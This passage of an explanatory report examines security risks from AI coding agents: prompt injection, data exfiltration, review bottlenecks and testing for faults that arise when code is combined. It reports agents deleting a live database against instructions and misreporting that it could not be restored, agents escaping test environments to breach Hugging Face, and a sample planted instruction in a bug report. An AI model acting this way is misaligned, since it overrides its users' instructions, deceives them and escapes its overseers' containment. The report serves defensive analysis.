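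Testing every possible program in advance is impractical. With *m* tools, a program that makes *k* calls in a row can choose them in *m*^*k* ways. For 20 tools and five calls, that is 3.2 million sequences, before counting the different inputs for each call. Nearly all of these sequences would be pointless, and many of the rest would do much the same thing, so a new program is not always a meaningfully new combination. For example, a thousand slightly different scripts that each add up a spreadsheet column carry little more risk than one.

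The tools change less often than the programs that call them. A team can review a refund tool once and give it a limit that applies whatever program calls it. A team can also save programs that worked, so that reviewers have fixed code to read. Cloudflare's *Code Mode* supports this with saved snippets. A saved snippet can still be unsafe in a new setting, as can the functions that agents save for later.

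A team can also record each program and read it afterwards. This helps an investigator find out what happened, if the team kept the record. In Codex, for example, exporting events to a company's own monitoring system is off by default. A record also can't undo what a program did. Discarding the environment removes the program's temporary files, but it doesn't recall an email the program sent or restore a row it deleted from an outside database.

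### How untrusted text gets into the code

A model receives instructions and data as one body of text. The developer's request, a web page, a customer's bug report and the output of the last command are all part of what the model reads before it writes the next piece of code. *LLMs Writing Code?* (Rempe, 2025) warns that models don't separate code from data. A stranger who writes some of the text a model reads can therefore influence what the agent does, which is called prompt injection.

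A bug report might include a sentence asking whoever fixes the bug to attach the project's settings file to the reply. A human developer would probably find this odd, but an agent may treat it as part of the task and write a command to attach the file. The test-server attacks that make an agent a confused deputy work the same way.

SQL injection has a similar cause, but programmers can reliably prevent it by sending the database the command and the user's input separately. Models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from other text. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in web pages and can scan incoming text for them, but both methods sometimes fail.

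Untrusted text can also take effect without influencing the model, if a script receives a tool's result as a string and passes it to something that runs code. Anthropic warns developers about this and advises them to validate results from outside. When a script handles the results itself, hostile text in them may never reach the model. In that case the text can't cause a prompt injection, but the model also can't notice anything strange about it.

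Prompt injection is most dangerous when an agent has private data, untrusted input and a way to send information out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025.

| What the agent has | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Private data and untrusted input | A planted instruction can cause wrong answers or damage files, but the attacker receives no secrets |
| Private data and an outward channel | The agent can leak data by mistake, but no stranger is directing it |
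| Untrusted input and an outward channel | A planted instruction can make the agent send unwanted messages, but there are no secrets to send |
| All three | A planted instruction can make the agent find private data and send it to the attacker |

Each of the three abilities is ordinary on its own. An assistant that answers questions about a company's customers needs access to private data, one that summarises web pages has to read untrusted input, and one that sends email can send data outside the company. A team may approve these abilities months apart, each for a good reason, and give all of them to the same agent. They can also combine through files. An agent that read customer records on Monday may have saved some of them in a folder that another agent, with access to email and the web, searches on Friday.

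Data can leave through channels that don't look like network connections, so these channels are easy to overlook. Claude Code's classifier treats comments, commit messages and pull request text as outgoing content if the project is public. It also blocks an agent from committing code that would send secrets elsewhere when run later, or a change that would publish more than before. Anthropic's examples of changes that publish more include a source map setting, the kind involved in the leak of Claude Code's own source code.

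Removing one of the three is often enough to prevent this kind of theft. In Codex's cloud version, passwords and keys configured for the environment are available only during setup, when the network is on. Codex removes them before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default. Varda and Pai keep keys out of the program altogether. The program calls a tool, and a supervisor outside the isolated environment adds the key. They conclude that the AI "cannot possibly write code that leaks any keys". That is reasonable for keys, but the program doesn't need a key to leak other data. If it can call both a customer database and an email tool, it can read customer records and email them out.

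### Three incidents

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin publicly described an early case. He had spent several days building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a company that lets people build and run software in a browser. Although he had told the agent to stop making changes, it ran a command that deleted his live database, which contained records of more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

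The cause of another incident is disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed employees, that Amazon's coding agent Kiro was involved in a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. According to the report, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate an environment. Amazon replied that the interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its two regions in mainland China. It blamed user error, saying that Kiro asks before it acts by default but the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. It added that the same thing could have happened with any tool.

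In the largest of the three incidents, AI agents got out of a test. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found that an autonomous system of agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no evidence of changes to the models and datasets it hosts for the public, but when it published the disclosure it was still working out whether the intrusion had affected customer or partner data. The agents took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

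OpenAI accepted that its models were responsible but denied malicious intent. It said they had acted only to solve a test they had been given, according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, also thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In a report published in August, OpenAI acknowledged that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

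### Combination or too much permission

A useful test for a fault of combination is whether the last action would have been safe if the earlier ones had not happened. It isn't enough that many things had to go wrong, because every failure has several necessary conditions. In the sales example, the last action would have been safe because the tests would have emptied a test database.

The Replit failure probably didn't come from two harmless changes clashing. A command that deletes a live database is destructive whatever came before it. The agent had permission to run that command, and the only safeguard was an instruction in the conversation. Amazon says the interruption in its cloud business also came from excessive permissions, since the engineer's role let a tool delete an environment it should not have been able to delete. The employees put more blame on Kiro's decision, but their account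 doesn't suggest a clash between harmless changes either.

The breach at Hugging Face was mainly a failure of containment, and it fits neither description well. It involved a very long series of actions, but they were not all harmless individually, because they included unauthorised access. Nor had anyone given the agents permission to enter Hugging Face's systems.

None of these incidents is a clear case of interference. That may be because such cases are rare, but they are also harder to recognise. The owner of a deleted database knows at once that something is wrong and can usually find the command responsible, but an outdated permission like Dana's may go unnoticed.

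The two kinds of fault can also occur together. In step 3 of the sales example, the agent copied a password that allowed changes, although the report only needed to read data. With a read-only password, the report would still have worked, and the tests would have failed with an error instead of deleting the records.

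## How far code review keeps up with the volume

Much of what a coding agent runs on its own machine never reaches a reviewer. Code that customers depend on usually still goes through a pull request, where a reviewer may notice that a change conflicts with code elsewhere in the program. Reviewing takes time, and at some companies the number of changes is growing faster than the number of reviewers.

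### What a reviewer can see

A reviewer sees the changed lines and the pull request's title and description. She checks whether the changes match the description and looks for mistakes. She can also open other files or run the code, but often she isn't required to.

Software teams once held formal inspection meetings with assigned roles. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), reviews are now quicker and usually involve a few colleagues who comment when they have time. The paper cites earlier research that found fewer defects after release when participation in review was wider, and a smaller share of useful comments when changes were larger.

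The reviewer of the bulk button would have to know about the cache to find the permission-cache fault, but the changed lines don't mention the cache, and its code may still be in someone else's open pull request.

She also has little reason to search, because the change is short, works as described, and passes its test. A short change can still have a large effect, since one new call can make a staff-only function public. The button's mistake is a missing step, so there is no faulty line for her to notice.

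### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

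The average active developer at the company opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. AI probably did not cause the whole increase. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same months and attributed a 1.46-fold increase to adopting and using the tools. The larger figure is the relevant one for reviewers, because they have to handle all the pull requests whatever the cause.

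If reviewers have *H* hours for *N* pull requests, each gets *H*/*N* hours. With the same hours and 2.09 times as many requests, each gets

*H* / (2.09*N*) ≈ 0.48 × *H*/*N*

Time per pull request therefore falls to about 48% of what it was, so a 30-minute review shrinks to about 14 minutes. The company-wide figures lead to the same result, since total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, and 1.5/3.1 is about 48%. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, which would cut the time per line to roughly 27% of what it was.

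This calculation assumes that each reviewer's hours stayed fixed. He and colleagues knew when reviews happened but not how long anyone spent reading, so the real reduction is unknown. The calculation also assumes that the company spread review time evenly, which it did not.

| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
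| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. These approvals don't show how carefully the reviewers read the code, or whether they read it at all.

Human review work increased despite these percentages, because the total grew so much. If the shares and the volume start from roughly the same period, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

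The reduction in human review affected the whole company, and reviewers do not seem to have given AI-authored code less scrutiny than other code. After adjusting for size, AI-authored pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as other pull requests by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge.

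Careful review stayed slow. Among pull requests with a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the increase. Overall waiting times fell in 2026 mainly because more changes skipped careful review. Late in the study, the company began approving some pull requests automatically after an AI review.

The time reviewers have to consider how changes fit together shrinks even faster. If 2.09 times as many changes are open at once, there are about 4.4 times as many pairs of changes. Nobody reviews every pair, but a reviewer who tries to keep track of other open changes has to remember more of them in less time.

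### Why stable revert rates are weak evidence about security

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that went unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. The merge rate measures how many changes get through review, so it can't show whether more lenient review lets through worse code.

Reverts, which undo a merged change, are more informative because they happen after the merge. They made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests by the end of the study. But a team reverts a change only if someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo it. Bugs that crash a program or break a page often meet those conditions within days, but many security faults don't. Dana's extra day of access produces no error message, and someone would have to check the log of opened files to discover it.

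Even then, the team would probably not revert anything, because the cache and the bulk button are both useful. They would probably open a new pull request that makes the button call the revoke function, so the revert count would never include the fault.

A rise in security faults could also be too small to detect from the number of reverts. If a company merges 10,000 changes and each has a 2% chance of being reverted, the expected number of reverts is 200, with a standard deviation of about 14 if they are independent. Ten more reverts for serious security faults would fall within that ordinary variation.

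The share of pull requests that are reverted can fall even as the number of reverts rises. In the company's data, reverts per developer grew about 1.4 times with AI use, while total pull requests per developer grew about 1.8 times.

He and colleagues also looked for fixes other than reverts. In the week after an AI-authored change was merged, its developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But the developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so the extra fixes probably reflect busier developers.

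The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and acknowledge that their measures miss defects and incidents. Their interpretation is fair for ordinary bugs, but the study did not measure security, which could have improved, stayed the same or become considerably worse.

### More code than releases

At that company, review did not keep up and the code was merged anyway. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of public projects, seems at first to show the opposite. It combined public GitHub data on more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use. The study matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, then compared the changes in their output.

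Developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents made 180% more commits than they would have without these tools. The number of projects they worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (versions packaged for people to use) by 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

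[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* measures how strongly a stage depends on the previous one, and *σ* measures how easily more code can replace human effort. The best fit to the autocomplete data is *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, so *ρ* = −3. As *A* grows without limit, *A*^−3 approaches zero and the expression approaches 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. In this model, even unlimited code raises the next stage's output by at most 59% unless people put in more effort or AI takes over some of the work at that stage.

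The researchers caution that the model is highly simplified. Interactive agents raised the number of files developers changed by 187%, far above this limit, probably because the agents also do some of the work of the later stages.

The gap may exist because people still have to check, integrate and approve what the models write before it ships. If so, fewer untested combinations reach users than the number of commits suggests, and removing that review to ship faster would also remove a protection.

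Alternatively, much generated code may never reach users for reasons unrelated to review, such as being an experiment, a personal tool or a product nobody wants. Demirer and colleagues found some support for this in app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not grow. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or users just didn't find them.

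With interactive agents, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Most of the gap between code and releases therefore appears before anyone opens a pull request, so review by colleagues probably explains only a small part of it. Developers reading and discarding their agents' output could explain some of the gap, and so could wordier code.

Release counts also understate how much code reaches users, because one release can contain any number of changes. If pull requests rise by 65% and releases by 20%, each release contains about 38% more pull requests on average, assuming the same share is merged and released. More changes run together for the first time in each release, so the number of new combinations can grow faster than the number of releases.

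### What studies of AI reviewers measure

AI reviewers can keep up with almost any volume of code if someone pays for the computing. Large studies of GitHub projects show how widely these reviewers are used and how quickly they finish, but provide much less evidence about which flaws they miss.

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 projects. Some review patterns involving AI agents were associated with faster decisions, but the quality of review did not improve. The researchers measured quality by six warning signs in the review process, such as a change of more than 500 lines or a missing description, none of which measures how many bugs a review missed.

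Both results partly reflect how the researchers defined their measures. One warning sign is that the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests, which will always be true in a project that runs one AI reviewer on everything. The researchers measured speed as days to a decision per thousand changed lines, so a 1,000-line change that takes two days counts as five times faster than a 100-line change that takes one. Agents tended to review larger changes in the projects where review became faster, so some of the gain may come from the size of the changes.

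*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review. Another 23% had reviews only from agents, which leaves about 16% with a recorded human review. Maintainers may have read some of the others without recording a review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports less alarming results for AI research projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for those with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific people may account for it. The human review rate for contributors classed as "fleet operators" fell below 30%. However, it was only about 50% for the same group in early 2024, before agents were in use, so part of the difference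 between them and other contributors comes from who they are.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when developers worked with AI, projects approved changes faster and with less scrutiny if the developer had little ownership of the code. These developers are probably the least likely to know the code's unwritten assumptions, which matter when it is combined with other code.

To measure what AI reviewers miss, Yang and colleagues collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, and traced each to the pull request that introduced it. An agent then reviewed that pull request without being told it contained a bug. The benchmark has 1,000 such tasks from open-source projects and 800 from a large company.

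On the open-source tasks, the best agent, running Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in one of its top five comments 71.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those that got past them and were discovered later, so it may add something to human review.

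The agents were weakest in the areas that matter most for combinations. They did worse when finding a bug required reasoning about distant parts of the code. Their performance also fell by up to 25.5% on the company's code, partly because more of its bugs were impossible to infer from the changed lines. Agents spent most of their time reading and searching, and the one running Opus 5 executed code in fewer than 10% of its steps.

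The benchmark may also contain few bugs that arise only when changes are combined. For bugs that surfaced after the merge, Yang and colleagues identified the pull request that had last changed the lines edited by the fix. If the bulk button had merged before the cache, they would trace a fix in the button's code to the button's pull request, which was harmless when reviewers saw it. They filtered out cases where the traced lines did not introduce the bug, so bugs like this one could be missing from the data. In *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026), reviewing agents approved about a quarter of changes that were exploitable only as a whole.

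An AI reviewer may also notice a problem and approve the change anyway, so a team that reads only the verdict will miss some of what the reviewer found. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked right but were wrong. In 163 reviews the model named a specific concern about how the code worked but still passed the patch, while in 106 it raised no concern. Of 27 rejections of correct patches, 24 pointed to a real defect, usually one that the official fix also had.

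### Whether a reviewer shares the author's blind spots

Different models often make the same coding mistakes, and two copies of one model share even more of them. A model reviewing code written by a model from the same family might therefore miss the flaws that the writing model tends to introduce.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested AI code review with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex. One model wrote a draft, and either the same model or the other one reviewed it. Tests then showed whether the review had repaired a failing draft or broken a working one.

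| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts repaired | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

A reviewing model's ability seems to matter more than its family, at least for whether code passes tests. If shared blind spots were the main problem, each model should review the other's drafts better than its own. This was only weakly true of GPT-5.5's drafts and not true of Claude's, which GPT-5.5 made worse on balance.

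Mixing models can still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), one review by the model that wrote the code and one by a different model found more defects than two reviews by the model that wrote the code. Small, cheap reviewers from another model family offered no advantage.

For faults that arise from combining code, missing information is probably a bigger obstacle to review than training shared by the reviewer and the model that wrote the code. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude reviewed code from its own model family and found five ordinary bugs in every run. It did much worse on some bugs that only knowledge of the subject would reveal. One function had a mistake in its method for estimating a rate between known values. In all five reviews, Claude questioned whether the data was sorted and then declared the function correct.

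A panel of four models from three families also detected five such bugs inconsistently, at rates from 0% to 100% depending on the bug and the family. The experiment was small, but the same difficulty would arise with the bulk button, because a second model that receives only the changed lines has no more information about the cache than the first.

Having one review agent explore more of the code base may be cheaper than adding more agents. Yang and colleagues raised detection by up to 5.8% with prompts that encouraged this exploration, which cost about 10% more. Using several agents raised detection by 4.7% and cost more than five times as much.

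### Slowing down, sorting by risk or leaving it to machines

The programmer Armin Ronacher writes in *The Final Bottleneck* that if changes arrive faster than people can review them, the queue keeps growing, and many changes go out of date before anyone can merge them. The agent project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 open pull requests when he wrote. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from people it doesn't already trust.

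The best reason to slow the inflow of changes is that it also reduces the number of combinations. Halving the number of open changes cuts the number of pairs to about a quarter, and people have a better chance of knowing what is in their own code base. The main drawback is that useful work, including security fixes, has to wait too. A limit on pull requests may also push developers towards scripts and small private tools that nobody reviews.

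A second option is to match review effort to risk. He et al. suggest that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. Yang et al. recommend more effort for more complex changes. If average review time per change has fallen to 48% of its former level, a team can still give the riskiest fifth of changes as much time as before and each of the rest about 35% of the former time.

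However, the risk of a combination often isn't visible in the change itself. A sorting rule would probably flag the bulk button because it edits permissions, but it might treat the cache as a routine speed improvement and a link from a public page to the invoice function as a layout change. Sorting by size or complexity would do worse, because all three changes can be short. A rule based on which data and functions a change touches would catch more of them, but someone has to know which data and functions are sensitive.

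The third option is to have machines review the code. They are the only reviewers whose capacity can grow with the volume, they can search the whole code base for every change, and they are improving quickly. But to keep the number of missed bugs constant while changes increase 2.09 times, a reviewer that misses 28% of bugs would have to miss only about 13%. And if thousands of companies rely on the same few models, a kind of bug that those models overlook could get through at all of them.

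Ronacher expects a machine to review the code before a person does, but argues that machines can't be accountable, so people still need to understand what they ship. He admits that he doesn't know how this will work if the pace keeps increasing. Holding people accountable doesn't by itself find bugs, and someone who approves 40 changes a day without reading them is accountable only in name. But accountability does give reviewers a reason to refuse changes they don't understand.

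For faults that arise when pieces of code are combined, the evidence best supports having automated tools search every change broadly while people focus on changes that involve permissions, money or private data. Companies would slow down only if the queue for those changes grew. Nobody has tested whether this approach catches more of these faults than current practice.

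## Which tests and proofs find faults of combination

Tests and automated proofs can cover far more combinations than a reviewer can keep in mind. They differ in how much of the system they examine, and nearly all need someone to state what the program must never do.

### How many combinations matter

A program with 100 components has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. A program with 200 components has 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 groups of three. Doubling the number of components therefore multiplies the pairs by about four and the groups of three by about eight.

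Most pairs of components never interact, so the number of pairs to check depends on the dependency graph, a map that links any two components that can affect each other. If each component has links to six others, a program with 100 components has 300 interacting pairs and one with 200 has 600, so doubling the size of the program only doubles the work.

Shared state makes the graph denser. In the file-sharing service, the cache and the bulk button never call each other, but both depend on the permissions table. Suppose 60 of a program's 200 components use one table. That table could link 1,770 pairs, about three times the 600 above. Components that only read the table can't disturb each other through it, so if 10 of the 60 also change it, 545 pairs remain. A list of which functions call each other would show none of these links.

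Shared credentials create links between components that the current code may not use. A component with the live database password could change any table the password gives access to, so a small edit to that component can affect every other component that reads those tables. In the sales example, the report and the tests became dangerous together once both used the same live password.

Data can also link components that are far apart. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a flaw in Open WebUI, an interface for AI models. Text from a user's prompt passed through several components before one of them inserted it unsafely into a web page. To find this flaw, a tester would have to follow the whole path, since checking neighbouring pairs of components might not reveal it.

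### Covering many combinations with few tests

Testers can cover every small combination without running every large one. They list the program's parameters (the settings and inputs that can vary) and choose tests so that every combination of values for any *t* parameters appears in at least one test. This is called *t*-way testing, and the set of tests is called a covering array.

For example, three on-off settings have eight possible combinations, but four tests cover every pair.

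| Test | Cache | Public links | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two columns contain all four on-off combinations. However, no test has all three settings on, so these tests could miss a fault that occurs only when all three are on.

The reduction in tests grows with the number of settings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2019) uses an example with ten on-off settings, which have 1,024 combinations. The settings form 120 groups of three, and each group has eight combinations, so there are 960 three-setting combinations to cover. Each test covers 120 of them, one from each group, so at least eight tests are needed. LogiGear Magazine, a publication about software testing, shows that 13 are enough.

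For *n* parameters with *v* values each, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to

*v*^*t* log *n*

according to NIST. Going from 100 parameters to 200 therefore adds only about 15% to the number of tests, although the number of groups of three rises eightfold. The number of values matters much more. For three-way testing, ten values per parameter instead of two would multiply the number of tests by about 125. NIST advises testers to keep to fewer than about ten values per parameter, and has produced test sets for more than 2,000 parameters.

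The method is useful only if real faults depend on few conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes studies from 1999 to 2004 in which one or two parameters caused most failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. NIST has not seen a failure that needed more than six. In a web server, a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused about 40% of failures, and pairs caused another 30%. Three or fewer parameters accounted for almost 90%, according to LogiGear Magazine. On this evidence, NIST calls four-way to six-way testing "effectively exhaustive", but acknowledges that such testing isn't guaranteed to find every defect.

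This approach could have helped with the Claude Code leak, which involved three packaging settings. A three-way test set covering those settings would have included at least one package with the dangerous combination. But a tester would have had to treat the absence of an optional file as a setting and check the package as well as the program.

### Why NIST's findings transfer poorly

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) argue that if every fault can be triggered by *n* or fewer parameters, testing all combinations of *n* parameters is in effect exhaustive. They limit this argument to variables with a small set of distinct values and to software whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events.

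The permission cache does not meet the condition about sequences. A pairwise test set would include a test that uses the bulk button with the cache on, but that test would pass unless it performed three actions in the right order.

The method also needs a known, fixed list of parameters. An agent can add a setting, a file or a route to existing data in any change, and the old test set won't vary the addition. A team could have an agent update the list after every merge, but that agent would have to notice the new parameter, which is much the same problem as noticing the cache.

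A fault that normal use rarely triggers can still be a serious security risk. Suppose a fault occurs only when six inputs each have a particular value, and each input has ten equally likely values. One request in a million will trigger it, or about one every 100 days for a service with 10,000 requests a day. A team might reasonably ignore the fault if it caused only an error message. But if it lets someone read private files, an attacker who discovers it can trigger it with every request. Testing every combination of values for the six inputs would take at least a million tests.

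NIST's counts don't measure how often this happens, because they describe failures rather than attacks. They are a good reason to test pairs and triples of settings, but they don't show that the remaining combinations are safe.

### What other methods examine

Other methods don't require a list of every parameter, but each has its own gaps.

| Method | What it takes in | What it can find across components | What it tends to miss |
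|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Program text | Data that flows from an untrusted source to a dangerous operation | Missing checks for which it has no rule, and conditions that exist only while the program runs |
| Fuzzing | A running program and large numbers of automatically generated inputs | Crashes anywhere the inputs reach | Wrong results that cause no crash, unless someone has written a check for them |
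| Tests of the merged system | The merged program, chosen inputs and expected results | Faults on the paths that the tests follow | Actions and orders of actions that nobody thought to test |
| Runtime monitoring | Events in the live system | Combinations that occur with real users and data | Harm that breaks none of its rules, or that happens before anyone responds |

Static analysis can follow data through a whole code base, but it depends on rules about what makes data safe. In the upload service that checks for "../" before another component decodes the file name, a tool might trace the name to the command that writes the file, but it will report nothing if its rules treat the check as sufficient.

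A scan result also applies only to the version of the code that was scanned. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, had four Claude models write Python programs for 26 prompts and then repair them, and scanned the programs with CodeQL and Bandit before and after the repairs. The average number of findings per program fell by 42% when the writing model received security guidance and an AI reviewer's comments, and by 57% when it also received the scanners' findings.

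However, about 19% of the 2,080 repairs introduced a type of finding that was absent before. A team that scans only the first draft would miss these. The larger reduction is also hard to interpret because the same scanners gave the feedback and scored the result, and a repair can stop a scanner from reporting a flaw without removing the flaw.

Fuzzing would not normally find the permission-cache fault, because nothing crashes, but it could easily do so if someone wrote the invariant as a check. Suppose a fuzzer starts with a user who has access and chooses at random among five actions: open a file, revoke one user, revoke in bulk, restore access, or wait a day. After each attempt to open a file, it checks that the user was refused if their access had been revoked. A run of three actions has a 1 in 125 chance of being "open, revoke in bulk, open", so 1,000 runs would produce that sequence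 about eight times. The difficult part is stating the invariant and including the new button among the actions.

A monitor needs the same invariant, but users supply the sequence of actions. The file-sharing service could compare the cached permissions it uses with the database, but doing this for every request would defeat the purpose of the cache. Checking a random 1% of requests would add little load. If 300 requests relied on an outdated permission, the monitor would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. Most of the 300 files would already have been opened by someone without permission, but the team would know about the fault and could look for the other affected requests.

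### When the tests pass and the code is insecure

Testing the merged system is the most direct way to find a fault of combination, and the STALE experiments relied on such tests. But developers usually write these tests to check features rather than security. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* shows how many vulnerabilities they can miss, even in small programs.

Seven agent programs, all running GPT-4o-mini, each attempted 150 Python tasks that involved writing secure code or repairing a known vulnerability. Of the 1,030 usable results, 252 passed the syntax and functional checks but triggered a security alarm from Bandit or from a formula that scored risky patterns. A manual review confirmed 170 of these as security failures, including 39 in which the agent had added a relevant but incomplete defence.

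In one task, the original program built a command from a user's input and ran it. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous command in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

In another failure, a planning agent divided a file-reading feature into tasks but left out the requirement to keep users inside a safe folder. A coding agent followed the plan, and a reviewing agent approved the result after checking that the feature was complete. Each step was consistent with the previous one, so nothing prompted a later agent to restore the missing requirement.

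Nine of the 170 cases resemble faults of combination. The code could look secure on its own, but its safety depended on conditions after deployment, such as whether earlier components had already checked the input. The reviewers classified all nine as partial failures because they couldn't tell from the code alone whether an attack would work. Testing each program in its intended environment might have shown whether it would.

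Comparing the output of several agent programs would often not have helped. In 107 of the 170 failures, at least three agent programs produced the same type of weakness on the same task. The programs all used the same model and similar prompts, so the study can't separate the model's influence from the task's.

The 170 failures don't give a failure rate for ordinary work. The researchers chose the tasks for their connection to security and, in later rounds, to find particular kinds of failure. GPT-4o-mini is also much weaker than current models, and the tasks did not involve large projects. The count could be too low even for these tasks, because the researchers reviewed only code that had triggered an alarm. A missing permission check that neither Bandit nor the scoring formula could detect would not be counted.

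### AI searches of whole code bases

AI agents are promising for finding faults that can't be seen in any single file, because they can read any file that might matter and don't need a specific rule for each flaw. In tests on whole code bases, agents found some real vulnerabilities but missed most of them when given little time or information.

*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 500 tasks from 290 projects. In each task, the model received a general description of a type of weakness and a project that contained an example of it. The model had to name the files that developers later changed to fix the vulnerability. It could run up to 15 commands to search and read files, but could not run the project's code.

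GPT-5.5 did best. On average, 31% of the files it named were correct, and it named 22% of the files it should have. For 38.4% of the tasks, no model named a single correct file. Only 28.4% of the fixes changed just one file, but the rest weren't necessarily for faults of combination, because a fix can repeat the same correction in several places.

The models did better on projects with most of their code in a few large files. This predicted success better than any other measured project feature, although all the features together explained only about 19% of the variation. The pattern suggests that spreading related code over many files makes an agent's search harder, at least when it can run only a few commands.

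Priyanshu and colleagues also gave the models the fixed version of each project. GPT-5.5, in the setting that scored best on the first task, still reported vulnerable files in 72% of the fixed projects. The benchmark counts all of these reports as false alarms, but some may have been correct, because a large project can contain another flaw of the same general type. The true false-alarm rate is therefore probably lower, but a team would still have to investigate each report.

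Static analysis tools showed the opposite pattern. Semgrep reported files in about 9% of the fixed projects and CodeQL in about 1%, but Semgrep found only 16% of the files it should have, and CodeQL 3%. A team could use a scanner on every change, since it raises few alarms, and an agent to search more broadly when someone has time to check the results.

*VulnGym* sets a stricter test but gives the agent more information. It contains 184 published security advisories from 23 open-source projects. The agent receives the advisory's title and description along with the vulnerable code, and must trace the path from where an attacker's input enters the program to where it does damage. A finding counts if each end is in the right file and within five lines of its reference location.

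In the hardest group, where paths have at least nine steps, the best of nine pairings of agent software and model found 7 of 31 advisories (22.6%). An advisory can have several paths, and the same pairing found 7 of the group's 46 paths (15.2%). The weakest pairing found 2 of the 31 advisories, so the differences between pairings are based on very few cases.

Long paths matter here because they usually cross several functions or files. In a separate test of smaller models, performance fell as paths got longer. Qwen3.5-9B found 6.4% of the advisories with short paths, 3.2% of those with medium paths and none of those with long paths.

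The agents struggled even when the researchers gave them part of the answer. Given the entry point, the best pairing located 30% of the places where the damage occurred. Given both the entry point and the place where the damage occurred, the agents found between 31% and 54% of the intermediate steps, and most of the steps they listed were not in the reference path. Some of those steps could have been reasonable, because two people might describe the same path at different levels of detail.

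### Why agents can break into systems and still miss most flaws

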